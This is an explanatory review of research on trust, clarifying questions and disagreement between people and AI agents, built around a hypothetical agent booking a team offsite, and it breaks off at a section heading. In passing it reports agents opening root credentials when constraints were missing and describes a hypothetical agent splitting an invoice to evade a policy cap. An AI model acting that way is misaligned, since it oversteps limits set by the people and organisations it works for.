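# Clarification, disagreement and trust between people and AI agents

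## What trust, clarification and conflict mean between a person and an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as booking travel, editing files or running code, as well as answering questions. People rarely spell out everything a task requires, so the agent has to find out what they want. The person and the agent will also sometimes disagree about a fact, a plan or a spending limit. How the agent handles unclear requests and disagreements affects whether the person trusts it and whether it deserves that trust.

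Most of the ideas used to study trust, clarification and conflict between people and AI agents are older than the agents themselves. Human factors research, which developed around autopilots and industrial controllers, studies when people rely on machines and when they should. Organisational psychologists have studied why people trust their colleagues and bosses, and psychologists of language have studied how two speakers come to believe they have understood each other. What holds between two people may not hold between a person and software, so it matters which of these findings researchers have tested with agents.

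Suppose an office manager types to an agent, "Book the team offsite in Lisbon in May, under 9,000 euros." The agent can see the team's calendars and pay with the company card. The manager has not said which week she wants, or whether the 9,000 euros must cover flights as well as rooms. The company's travel policy caps the nightly room rate and requires the finance team to approve non-refundable bookings, and the cheapest fares and rooms are non-refundable. The agent therefore has two principals (people or organisations whose instructions it acts on), the manager and the company.

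### Trust and what it rests on

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Most research on automation uses this definition. The "agent" can be a machine or another person acting on someone's behalf. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, as the manager does when the fare is non-refundable. If she could cancel every booking for free, she would hardly need to trust the agent, since she could look at the result and undo it.

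The standard definition in organisational research is different. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", on the expectation that the second party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. This makes trust an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude. Lee and See borrowed a psychological account in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, with other influences entering along the way, and they wanted a word for the attitude alone.

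The two definitions fit together fairly easily. *Trust Us* proposes a simple model of trust in AI in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. The manager may think equally well of the agent whether it is reserving a table for dinner or paying for a block of non-refundable rooms, but be willing to let it make only the dinner reservation unsupervised. The attitude is the more useful meaning for AI agents because it leaves open what the person will do.

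Trust belongs to the person, unlike trustworthiness, which belongs to whoever or whatever the person might trust. Earlier writers had listed as many as ten characteristics of trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three.

Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results within a domain. An excellent analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer, so trust based on ability does not extend far beyond the kind of task that earned it. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost therefore lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle.

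Mayer and colleagues use the example of a would-be mentor to show that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to a junior employee might hear about the employee's mistakes and use the information for the company's benefit. A kind mentor without much skill may tell the wrong people and do damage. They also describe a manager of doubtful integrity who looks after one favourite at everybody else's expense. They don't predict whether the favourite will trust him, since the favourite must wonder when the manager will mistreat him too. An agent could put the office manager in the favourite's position. If it gets her a nicer hotel by splitting the invoice so that each part falls under the policy's cap, it has helped her but also shown her that it is willing to get around rules.

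This account of trust may not apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party that the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. Lee and See adapted the three grounds for machines as performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended). With an autopilot, any good will belongs to the designers. A conversational agent is harder to classify, because users readily see good will in the system itself.

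Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, trace the difficulty to the word "help" in Lee and See's definition of trust. A calculator helps an engineer, but a good assistant helps by understanding what the engineer is trying to do and adapting to it. They cite a study in which people perceived a chatbot as more benevolent when it wrote in a warm, humanlike style than when it wrote in a technical one. This is some evidence that benevolence is a basis for trust in AI systems. It is also slightly worrying, because a warm style is easy to produce and the user can learn little from it about whose interests the system serves.

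This is why researchers on robots and AI now commonly distinguish two kinds of trust, a division that *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) credits to Park and colleagues. Performance-based trust concerns reliability, capability and competence, and it is all people need to leave a robot alone with a critical factory job. Relation-based trust means accepting the robot as a social agent, and Matthews and colleagues tie it above all to sincerity and ethical conduct. Ability is part of performance-based trust, while benevolence and integrity belong mostly to relation-based trust.

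In the offsite example, booking the wrong week would damage the manager's performance-based trust in the agent. If the agent told her a room was refundable after reading that it was not, and she later found out, her relation-based trust would suffer even if the trip went well.

It is less clear how far the two kinds of trust can be separated in practice. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) calls them inseparable in the home, arguing that residents will not welcome a robot that is accurate but opaque and will ignore one that is friendly but unreliable. This is compatible with Mayer and colleagues' view, because a person may need both kinds of trust before accepting a robot and still lose one while keeping the other. Lee and See add, from research on close relationships, that trust based on understanding the other's motives is less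 fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If that carries over to agents, a user who knows what an agent is for and whose instructions it follows should forgive a botched booking more easily than a user who knows only that it has been reliable.

### Why reliance can rise when trust does not

Reliance is what the person does when they accept the agent's output, use it or leave it unchecked. Trust raises or lowers reliance, but so do workload, lack of time, the person's confidence in their own skill and the effort the alternatives would take.

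Suppose the manager checks every fare on Monday before the agent pays. On Thursday two colleagues are off sick, and she approves the whole itinerary after a glance at the total. Her opinion of the agent hasn't changed, but she has less time to check, so anyone who judged her trust from her behaviour would wrongly conclude that it had grown. Conversely, people who trust a system and mean to use it may leave it switched off because engaging it takes longer than doing the job by hand.

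An experiment with language models found a pattern close to the Thursday one. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant about what they wanted, while the other half got an answer straight away. The people who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of the assistant's answers unchanged, compared with 46 per cent in the other group, but the two groups' ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

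"Did not differ significantly" is a weaker claim than "did not differ", and with 90 people in each group a small difference could easily have gone undetected. When Zheng and colleagues asked the first group directly, most agreed that the questions had made them trust the final answer more. Perhaps people's general opinion of the assistant stayed the same while their opinion of this particular answer rose. The result still means that trust can't be inferred directly from behaviour, but it also means that "trust in the agent" is too imprecise a phrase for some purposes.

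### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust led some paper mill operators to reject automated controllers and lose the benefit of them.

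A person can have about the right amount of trust overall and still trust the system too much or too little in most cases. Lee and See therefore add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If an agent is excellent at finding fares but poor at reading cancellation terms, a manager who thinks of it as "pretty good" is right on average, but she checks the fares more than she needs to and the terms too little. She needs trust that fits the case at hand, which here is the cancellation terms of one hotel.

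Calibration does not guarantee a good result either. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people and AI systems working together, cites conflicting experiments and quotes one explanation, that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the manager misreads Portuguese cancellation terms just as often as the agent does, knowing when to doubt the agent doesn't help her, because her own reading is no better. It can also make sense for people to rely on a system that is worse than they are at a task if doing so frees their attention for something more important. For example, an office manager with a fire inspection that afternoon might reasonably accept a slightly overpriced flight.

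### Grounding, or understanding well enough to go on

All this assumes that the agent has understood the request. The usual starting point for defining "understood" is *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). Common ground is what two people mutually know, believe and assume, and grounding is the process by which they add to it.

Their central claim is that an utterance contributes to a conversation only once the listener has shown that they understood it. In one of their recorded exchanges, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she had understood it. Clark and Schaefer (1989) had worked out this account earlier in *Contributing to Discourse*, which divides a contribution into two phases. In the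 first, one person presents an utterance. In the second, the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, and the first person registers that evidence.

Silence is poor evidence that a listener has understood, and people usually look for more positive signs, such as an acknowledgement like "uh huh" or continued attention. Often the sign is a relevant next turn. An answer that suits the question shows that the listener understood the question. According to Clark and Brennan, both sides need only believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

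That criterion depends on the stakes. British callers to directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, because an approximate telephone number is useless. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two friends, Don and Michael, arranging to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the time. The two people can also set different standards, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood a game long after the child is satisfied.

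For an agent, the purpose can change during a task. An agent can start looking at Lisbon hotels knowing only that the trip is "in May", but it needs exact dates before it pays for one.

By this account, the manager's one-line request was not careless. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the work that both sides do together, and a rough sentence plus a quick "which week?" often takes less work than a complete specification. That works well in conversation, where the reply comes at once. When switching speakers takes effort, as in email or letters, people try to do more in a single turn. An agent that works for an hour and returns a full itinerary is closer to email than to a chat across a desk. The itinerary also looks like a relevant next turn, so the manager may take it as a sign that the agent understood her. If it gives dates in the second week of May, she can see how the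 agent filled the gap, but only if she reads the dates.

A thorough exchange establishes what someone meant, but whether the resulting plan is any good depends on prices, rules and delivery times. Zheng and colleagues designed their experiment around this difference. Each decision had a constraint that the answer had to meet and a preference between answers that could all meet it. In the smart-lock case, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether participants would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. For some of those who chose to install it themselves, the assistant then recommended a lock that suited that choice but took two weeks to arrive, too late to meet the deadline.

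The offsite request contains both constraints and preferences, and the wording does not always show which is which. The 9,000 euros is a constraint. A riverside hotel would be a preference if the manager said, when asked, that she wanted one. The room-rate cap is a constraint that she never mentioned and may not know about, because it comes from the other principal. An agent could ask her about the river, understand her answer correctly and still break the cap by choosing a riverside hotel whose rooms cost too much.

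### Where clarification ends and conflict begins

The manager's request is underspecified because she left out the week. An underspecified request omits or leaves ambiguous something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants. Nobody disagrees about the week, so the manager can resolve the problem by typing "the 12th to the 14th".

Suppose the agent searches those dates and finds only one hotel within the budget, at a non-refundable rate. The manager tells it to book. The agent replies that the policy requires finance to approve the booking first, and she answers that finance takes a week and the rooms will be gone by then. They understand each other fully but disagree about what should happen next. This is a conflict, which here means a disagreement between user and agent about a fact, a plan, a goal, a value or who decides. We can say that the agent "wants" something different without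 implying that it has desires. This can mean only that its instructions and the information it has found support one action, while the manager is asking for another.

A workable test is to imagine that the agent knew everything the manager meant and preferred. If no problem would remain, the agent needs clarification. If the two would still be in conflict, more questions about her wishes will not help. The National Academies report similarly distinguishes coordination, which concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, from cooperation, which involves negotiating differing goals. It treats trust as part of both, but suggests that trust directly affects the immediate outcome in cooperation.

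In real exchanges, clarification can turn into conflict. If the agent asks whether the 9,000 euros includes flights and the manager says it covers only rooms, she has clarified her request. If the company counts flights against the same budget, her answer has also uncovered a conflict, possibly one that neither of them knew about. A manager who has never read the travel policy may see only that the agent won't book a hotel, and think it is incompetent. According to the same report, people may distrust AI systems that perform well, because the systems act on a wider range of information than the people have.

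The wording of a question can also blur the line. "Would you prefer the refundable rate?" sounds like a request for the manager's preference, but if the policy requires finance to approve the cheaper rate, the agent cannot book that rate on her answer alone.

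## Deciding whether, what and when to ask

When an agent notices that the manager never said which week in May she wants, it has three choices. It can ask her and wait for the answer. It can pick a week, tell her which one it assumed and carry on. Or it can pick a week and carry on without telling her. An agent that never notices the gap also guesses silently, and the manager can't tell whether it noticed.

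The agent can narrow some gaps by itself before it has to ask or guess about the rest. For example, the team's calendars might rule out the first and last weeks of May and make the 12th to the 14th look more likely than the week after.

### When a question is worth its cost

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz treated this kind of choice as a problem of expected utility. The software estimates what acting, doing nothing and asking the user would each be worth on average, and takes the best option. For a single gap, the comparison between guessing and asking needs five quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right, and q the chance that the user's answer settles the matter correctly. Let R be the value of a right result, W the value of a wrong one (usually negative) and c the cost of asking, which includes both the interruption and the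 wait. Then:

- acting on the guess is worth p × R + (1 − p) × W
- asking first is worth q × R + (1 − q) × W − c

An agent should ask when the value of asking exceeds the value of guessing, which is when (q − p) × (R − W) is greater than c. Here q − p is how much the question raises the chance of a right result, R − W is how much better a right result is than a wrong one, and c is the burden of the interruption.

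Suppose the calendars make the 12th to the 14th 70 per cent likely, so p is 0.7, and the manager knows which week she wants, so q is 1. A correct booking is worth 100, and asking reduces that value by 5. The rooms are non-refundable and a booking in the wrong week loses 400, so W is −400. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400, or −50, while asking is worth 95. Leaving the trip unbooked is worth 0, which is also better than guessing. The agent may guess only if it is at least 99 per cent sure of the week, because at 99 per cent the expected loss from guessing (0.01 × 500) equals the 5 lost by asking.

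If the rooms are refundable, the loss from a wrong booking might be only 10, a fortieth of what it was. Guessing is now worth 67 but asking is still worth 95, and the threshold for guessing falls only to about 0.955. It hardly moves because booking the wrong week still forfeits the 100 that the right one would have brought, and the loss of 5 from an interruption is small next to that. The loss from interrupting matters more here. If the manager is presenting to the board and that loss rises to 30, the threshold drops to 0.94 for the non-refundable rooms and 0.73 for the refundable ones. At 70 per cent confidence, guessing is then almost as good as asking if the rooms are refundable.

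Stating an assumption falls between asking and guessing, and its value depends on whether the user can still correct it. Suppose the agent books refundable rooms and writes "I have assumed the 12th to the 14th" at the top of the itinerary. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the manager catches a wrong week in time, and changing the booking costs 10, this option is worth 91. That is slightly worse than asking if a question lowers the value by 5, and slightly better if it lowers it by 10. With a non-refundable booking, the note is nearly useless because it only tells her about the loss sooner.

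The rule's accuracy depends on its inputs, and the agent has to estimate p itself. An agent that is 99.5 per cent sure of the week but is right only 70 per cent of the time will book the non-refundable rooms and lose 50 on average. An agent that hasn't noticed the gap behaves as if p were 1.

It is also easy to overestimate q. The manager may not have decided between the two weeks, in which case her answer may be no better than the agent's guess and the question costs 5 for nothing. She cannot answer some questions at all, such as whether finance will approve a non-refundable rate. The agent also has to be able to use the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by measuring a question's value as the expected result if a particular agent asks, minus the expected result if the same agent carries on as it otherwise would. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing,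 and one that misuses it can do worse than if it had not asked.

The rule also evaluates each question separately. An assistant might ask ten questions that each pass the test and still be one that nobody wants to use, because the tenth interruption is probably more disruptive than the first. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking during a long task: the user has to switch attention, the work stops until the reply comes, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. The loss of confidence is hard to quantify and depends on how people react to being asked.

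### How often current agents ask

In the experiments on agents that follow, no person answered the questions. Either nobody replied, or a language model with access to the complete task played the user, replying at once and never losing patience. The experiments measure whether the task was done correctly, but not whether anyone would trust the agent afterwards. They are therefore informative about how much a missing detail harms the result and how much a good answer improves it, but much less informative about the burden of interrupting someone.

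*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found that agents seldom ask, and ask least when the missing information is a rule. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs. One version stated everything, and each of the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, the full version asked for a line count, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identified the file without saying what to produce.

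They ran every version three times on each pairing of five models with four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context and runs its tools. The models were recent ones from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM series. When everything was stated, the agents completed the task and kept to its constraints in 76.5 per cent of runs. The table gives percentages for the six incomplete versions.

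| What was unclear | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

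When the goal was missing, the agents had difficulty going on and asked in almost a third of runs. When a constraint was missing, they could continue without it, and they asked in about one run in twenty. They finished these tasks as often as the fully specified ones but broke the unstated rule nearly every time. In the offsite example, such an agent would be far more likely to ask what kind of event to book than whether the company caps the room rate.

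The zero in the bottom row needs careful interpretation, because the scoring holds agents to rules that nobody had told them. Still, they could have been more careful in some cases. In one task, creating a storage bucket, agents opened a packet of root credentials when constraints were missing but left it alone when the task was fully specified. A careful human assistant might have asked before opening it.

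Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang, Li and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. This generously assumes that the answer would have restored everything that was missing. On that assumption, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent and overtakes success with an ambiguous goal, at 31.6 per cent. With a missing constraint, it rises only from zero to 3.2 per cent, because the agents rarely asked. When they did ask, they would have succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, so the questions were worth asking.

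This suggests that a blank can be safer than a vague phrase, as long as someone is there to answer. Similarly, when Pu and colleagues compared ways of removing information from a request, vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident, incorrect assumptions, while deleting the detail altogether sometimes let them see that something was missing. The manager's "in May" is vague in this way, since it sounds like a date.

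How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, against 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3 per cent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 per cent in OpenClaw. So a user who knows how often a model checks with her in one product can't assume it will check as often in another.

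Agents also sometimes leave a task unfinished without asking for help. For one pairing of model and harness, Huang, Li and colleagues looked at the 112 runs with a missing goal in which the agent broke no rule but didn't finish. The agent had asked a question in 55 of them and had not in the other 57.

Agents that write research reports ask even less. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports on what they find. To learn what people leave out, the team first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and then had to reword. In 176 cases, the final wording contained information that the original lacked, mostly about scope (a period, place or population), technical terms or what the answer should contain. The team then removed the same kinds of information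 from questions in three existing benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses by which of the three choices the agent had made.

The most common response was to answer without any sign of noticing the gap. GPT-5.4 with search tools had the highest rate of asking in any condition. On the most heavily stripped questions from one benchmark, it asked in 18.1 per cent of runs and missed the gap in 74.3 per cent. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 4.4 per cent of runs under any condition. When agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead.

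The resulting reports can look sound. One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsillectomy was removed, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score against a checklist for the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the benchmarks, though, removing information did not significantly change how often the cited sources supported the agents' claims, so a user who checks the citations may not realise that the report answers a different question from hers.

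In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it never noticed the gap. They suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is severe, and miss mild ones because a plausible reading is easy to find. If so, the gaps were worse in the runs where the agent stated an assumption, and the comparison doesn't show that stating it did any harm. Stating an assumption also lets the user check it, a benefit that a score for the finished report doesn't measure.

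Some agents have the opposite fault. Pu and colleagues built 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks in the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repair). They ran agents on these tasks to test how much each deletion mattered. Some deletions made every attempt fail, some made outcomes vary between attempts, and some were harmless because the agent could work out the missing information. The agents could ask a simulated user questions, but it answered only those about the deleted information and otherwise told them to use their judgement.

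On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73 per cent. In the runs where they asked, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions and Sonnet 1.1. Being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries by 32 percentage points for both models, so Sonnet got the same benefit from far fewer questions. A language model that judged the questions found unnecessary ones in 38 per cent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any. Gemini 3 Flash's more common fault was asking too little, which the judge found in 31 per cent of the runs where Gemini asked any.

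GPT-5.2 looks better on the software tasks, where it asked in 81 per cent of runs and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Sonnet asked in 11 per cent of runs and its success rate stayed at 79 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on how much the user minds being asked, which Pu and colleagues did not measure. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

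In one experiment, researchers tested whether an agent adjusts when told that its user is busy. Sonnet 4.5 did the tool-use tasks with a note in its instructions saying either that the user was waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the busy executive, the number of questions over 300 runs fell from 266 to 124, and the gain from asking, measured as partial progress on the task, fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. Sonnet also asked more when the missing information was critical than when it could infer it. So the agent was at least sensitive to the two considerations that have to be balanced in the rule for asking, how much depends on the answer and how much the question burdens the user.

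The extra questions seem to have brought diminishing returns. With neither note, Sonnet asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, so the last 80 questions to the waiting user added only 2.3 points. The manager might well accept the extra questions if she were at her desk with nothing else to do, but resent them during a meeting.

### Choosing the question

A question can teach the agent a lot about the user without changing what it should do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about her but wouldn't help it choose between the flights. Asking whether she has to arrive by a certain time could. Decision theory distinguishes between how informative an answer is and how much it helps in making the decision, a distinction they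 trace to Ronald Howard's 1966 work.

They trained agents to judge a question's worth by trial. At a given point in a conversation with a simulated user, the agent ran the rest of the task several times after asking the question and several times without asking it, with the user's hidden goal unchanged. The average difference in results estimated the question's worth. A small predictor learned to forecast these differences, and the agent itself learned from the same runs. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest forecast, if that forecast is above zero. The agents repeated the comparisons as they learned, because a question becomes worth more as an agent gets better at using answers and less as it gets better at guessing.

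The agents started from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On travel-planning tasks, the training raised the success rate from 26.7 to 63.7 per cent, while the best rival method reached 50.5 per cent. On a test of whether the agent asks when a request is incomplete and proceeds otherwise, accuracy rose from 65.7 to 84.0 per cent.

In the same study, Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried steering the training towards questions that revealed the most about the user. In each of six settings, this did worse than steering it towards questions that improved the result. In two of them, airline and telecoms customer service, it did worse than no steering at all. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

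A question doesn't help if the person can't answer it, however valuable the answer would be. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in software repair. They had a language model rewrite bug reports from an existing benchmark to remove some kinds of information. Without any clarification, a coding agent solved 43.8 per cent of the full reports in their sample of 700 and 23.7 per cent of the rewritten ones.

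The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it, to find out which information mattered most. Details of the error, such as the message shown when the program crashed, had the strongest link with success, followed by how the fix should work and then by a description of the correct behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide. It makes sense, though, because error messages often point to the faulty file, unlike descriptions of what the program ought to do.

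Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the information and the shortened one didn't. They found that answerable questions tend to be about things the user can observe. A person who reports a bug can say what URL appears in an error message, but probably doesn't know "the internal state of the cache manager". Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the agent may learn little from the reply.

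They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write relevant and answerable questions, also rewarding it for variety and for not repeating what the report already contained. A simulated user answered the questions, and a separate coding agent attempted the fix. About 37 per cent of fixes succeeded with either CLARITI's or GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Asking more questions often didn't help, partly because the extra answers filled the coding agent's context with material it couldn't use.

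The simulated user in this study knew only what was in the full bug report. A real user might have forgotten much of it, or might be able to learn more by running the program again. So the study gives a good idea of which questions are worth asking, but it is less certain how many real people could answer them.

In the offsite example, "Which week?" is both relevant and answerable. "What is the finance team's rule on non-refundable rates?" is relevant, but the manager may not know, so the agent would do better to check the travel policy or ask finance. "Would you rather be near the river or in the old town?" is easy for her to answer but irrelevant if only one hotel fits the budget. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that agents need to learn which gaps they can fill by searching further and which only the user can fill.

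The wording of a question also matters. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the most common fault in the agents' questions was packing several into one. Agents also misread a fair number of the answers. The judge found that GPT-5.2 had misread an answer in 30 per cent of the runs in which it asked a question. Such misreadings lower q even when the user has answered well.

### When to ask during a long task

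A clarifying question can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends thirty steps building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. The paper explains the damage in terms of commitment, the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing information. If half of the steps did and the agent can't undo them, an answer is now at most half as valuable as it would have been at the start.

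Waiting to ask is sometimes better, because at the start of a task the agent hasn't yet opened the files or calendars that might answer its question. Waiting can raise p, the chance that the agent's guess is right, but it also reduces how much an answer can still correct. The best time to ask depends on which of these changes faster.

To measure the second effect, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, switched off the agents' ability to ask, and inserted a message containing the missing information, worded like "By the way, I should have mentioned". The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the agent normally needed when it had full information. In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never got it. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means the file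 or data source that the agent should use.

| What was missing | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, software repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
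| Constraint, software repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start, but by 30 per cent most of the benefit had gone. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10 per cent mark came at the first or second step, and in practice the agent needed to know the goal almost as soon as it started.

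The study's abstract makes the stronger claim that clarification of any kind after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The software tasks contradict this, since agents given a missing goal, input or constraint 90 per cent of the way through still did better than agents never given it. The office tasks were so hard that even fully informed agents mostly failed, and timing made no reliable difference when the goal was missing. The samples are also small, with 18 combinations of task and model behind the first row. The results are noisy enough that agents scored 1.00 when inputs arrived late and 0.83 when they had them from the start.

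It is safer to conclude that earlier answers are generally more useful, and that how quickly they lose value depends on the task. Gulati and colleagues point out that the tool-use tasks usually have one correct approach, so an early mistake wastes most of the run. A coding agent that learns the goal late can sometimes still revise its code.

They also recorded when agents asked questions on their own, in 300 sessions on the office tasks with a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are late for a question about the goal if the tool-use results carry over to the office tasks, though the office tasks gave no clear sign that they do. GPT-5.2 asked sooner and more often than Sonnet but succeeded in only 3 per cent of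 its sessions, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet.

Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark and found much higher rates of asking (87, 79 and 32 per cent). The two teams used different selections of tasks and may have set up the agents differently. This discrepancy and the differences between harnesses in *AM-Bench* are good reasons not to treat any single figure as a model's rate of asking.

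The share of steps completed is a convenient way to compare tasks, but for the offsite the payment matters most because the company can't get the money back. Before starting, the agent should ask which week to book, since every later step depends on it. It can wait to ask about the neighbourhood until it has a shortlist and knows whether there is a choice to make. If it still has a question about a non-refundable room when it reaches the payment page, it should ask before paying, even if that interrupts the manager.

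## How answering an agent's questions changes trust and checking

A clarifying question can also change how carefully a person reads the answer. Suppose the office manager has told the agent which week she wants and that she would like a hotel near the river. She may then check the itinerary more closely because she has just been thinking about dates and hotels, or less closely because she and the agent have already discussed them. Experiments with simulated users can't show which is more likely.

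In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng and colleagues studied what people did with an answer after helping to specify it, including when the answer was wrong.

### How the experiment worked

Each participant made three decisions from a pool of six: buying earbuds for cycling, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a first car and arranging a dinner for six. Each decision had three parts, and each part had one constraint and one open preference. A written brief stated the constraints and stayed on the screen. For the New York trip, the hotel had to cost less than $360 a night including mandatory fees, lunch had to be available at about 12.30 on Saturday, and nothing in the afternoon could require advance booking and payment.

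Participants sent the assistant a prewritten request. Half then answered two questions, each about a different part of the decision. In one, the assistant asked whether they would like a quieter hotel with more character or a central one on a livelier street, and named a drawback of each. The other half got no questions. Everyone then received an answer of about 200 words, with one paragraph for each part of the decision.

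The researchers had prepared these paragraphs in advance, so they controlled what was wrong with each answer. Each participant saw three answers, of which one met every constraint and the other two each broke one. In one faulty New York plan, the assistant recommended a hotel at $339 a night plus a mandatory $45 fee, for a total of $384.

For people who had answered questions, one of the two mistakes was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and the other was in a part that it had not. For example, some participants were given the hotel mistake after saying what kind of hotel they liked, while others were given it after answering questions about lunch and the afternoon. The assistant always followed the preferences that people had expressed, and it chose between the two options at random where it had not asked. Each of the 18 planted mistakes appeared equally often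 inside and outside the topics asked about, so a difference between the two can't be due to some mistakes being easier to spot.

Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds reading each answer before either accepting it or marking the paragraphs they wanted changed and writing what they would ask for. The instructions told them to compare the answer with the requirements but didn't mention errors. The mistakes were fairly hard to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken constraint and only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's own source. The main experiment therefore used only broken constraints, and its results may not apply to factual errors.

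### What people did with the answers

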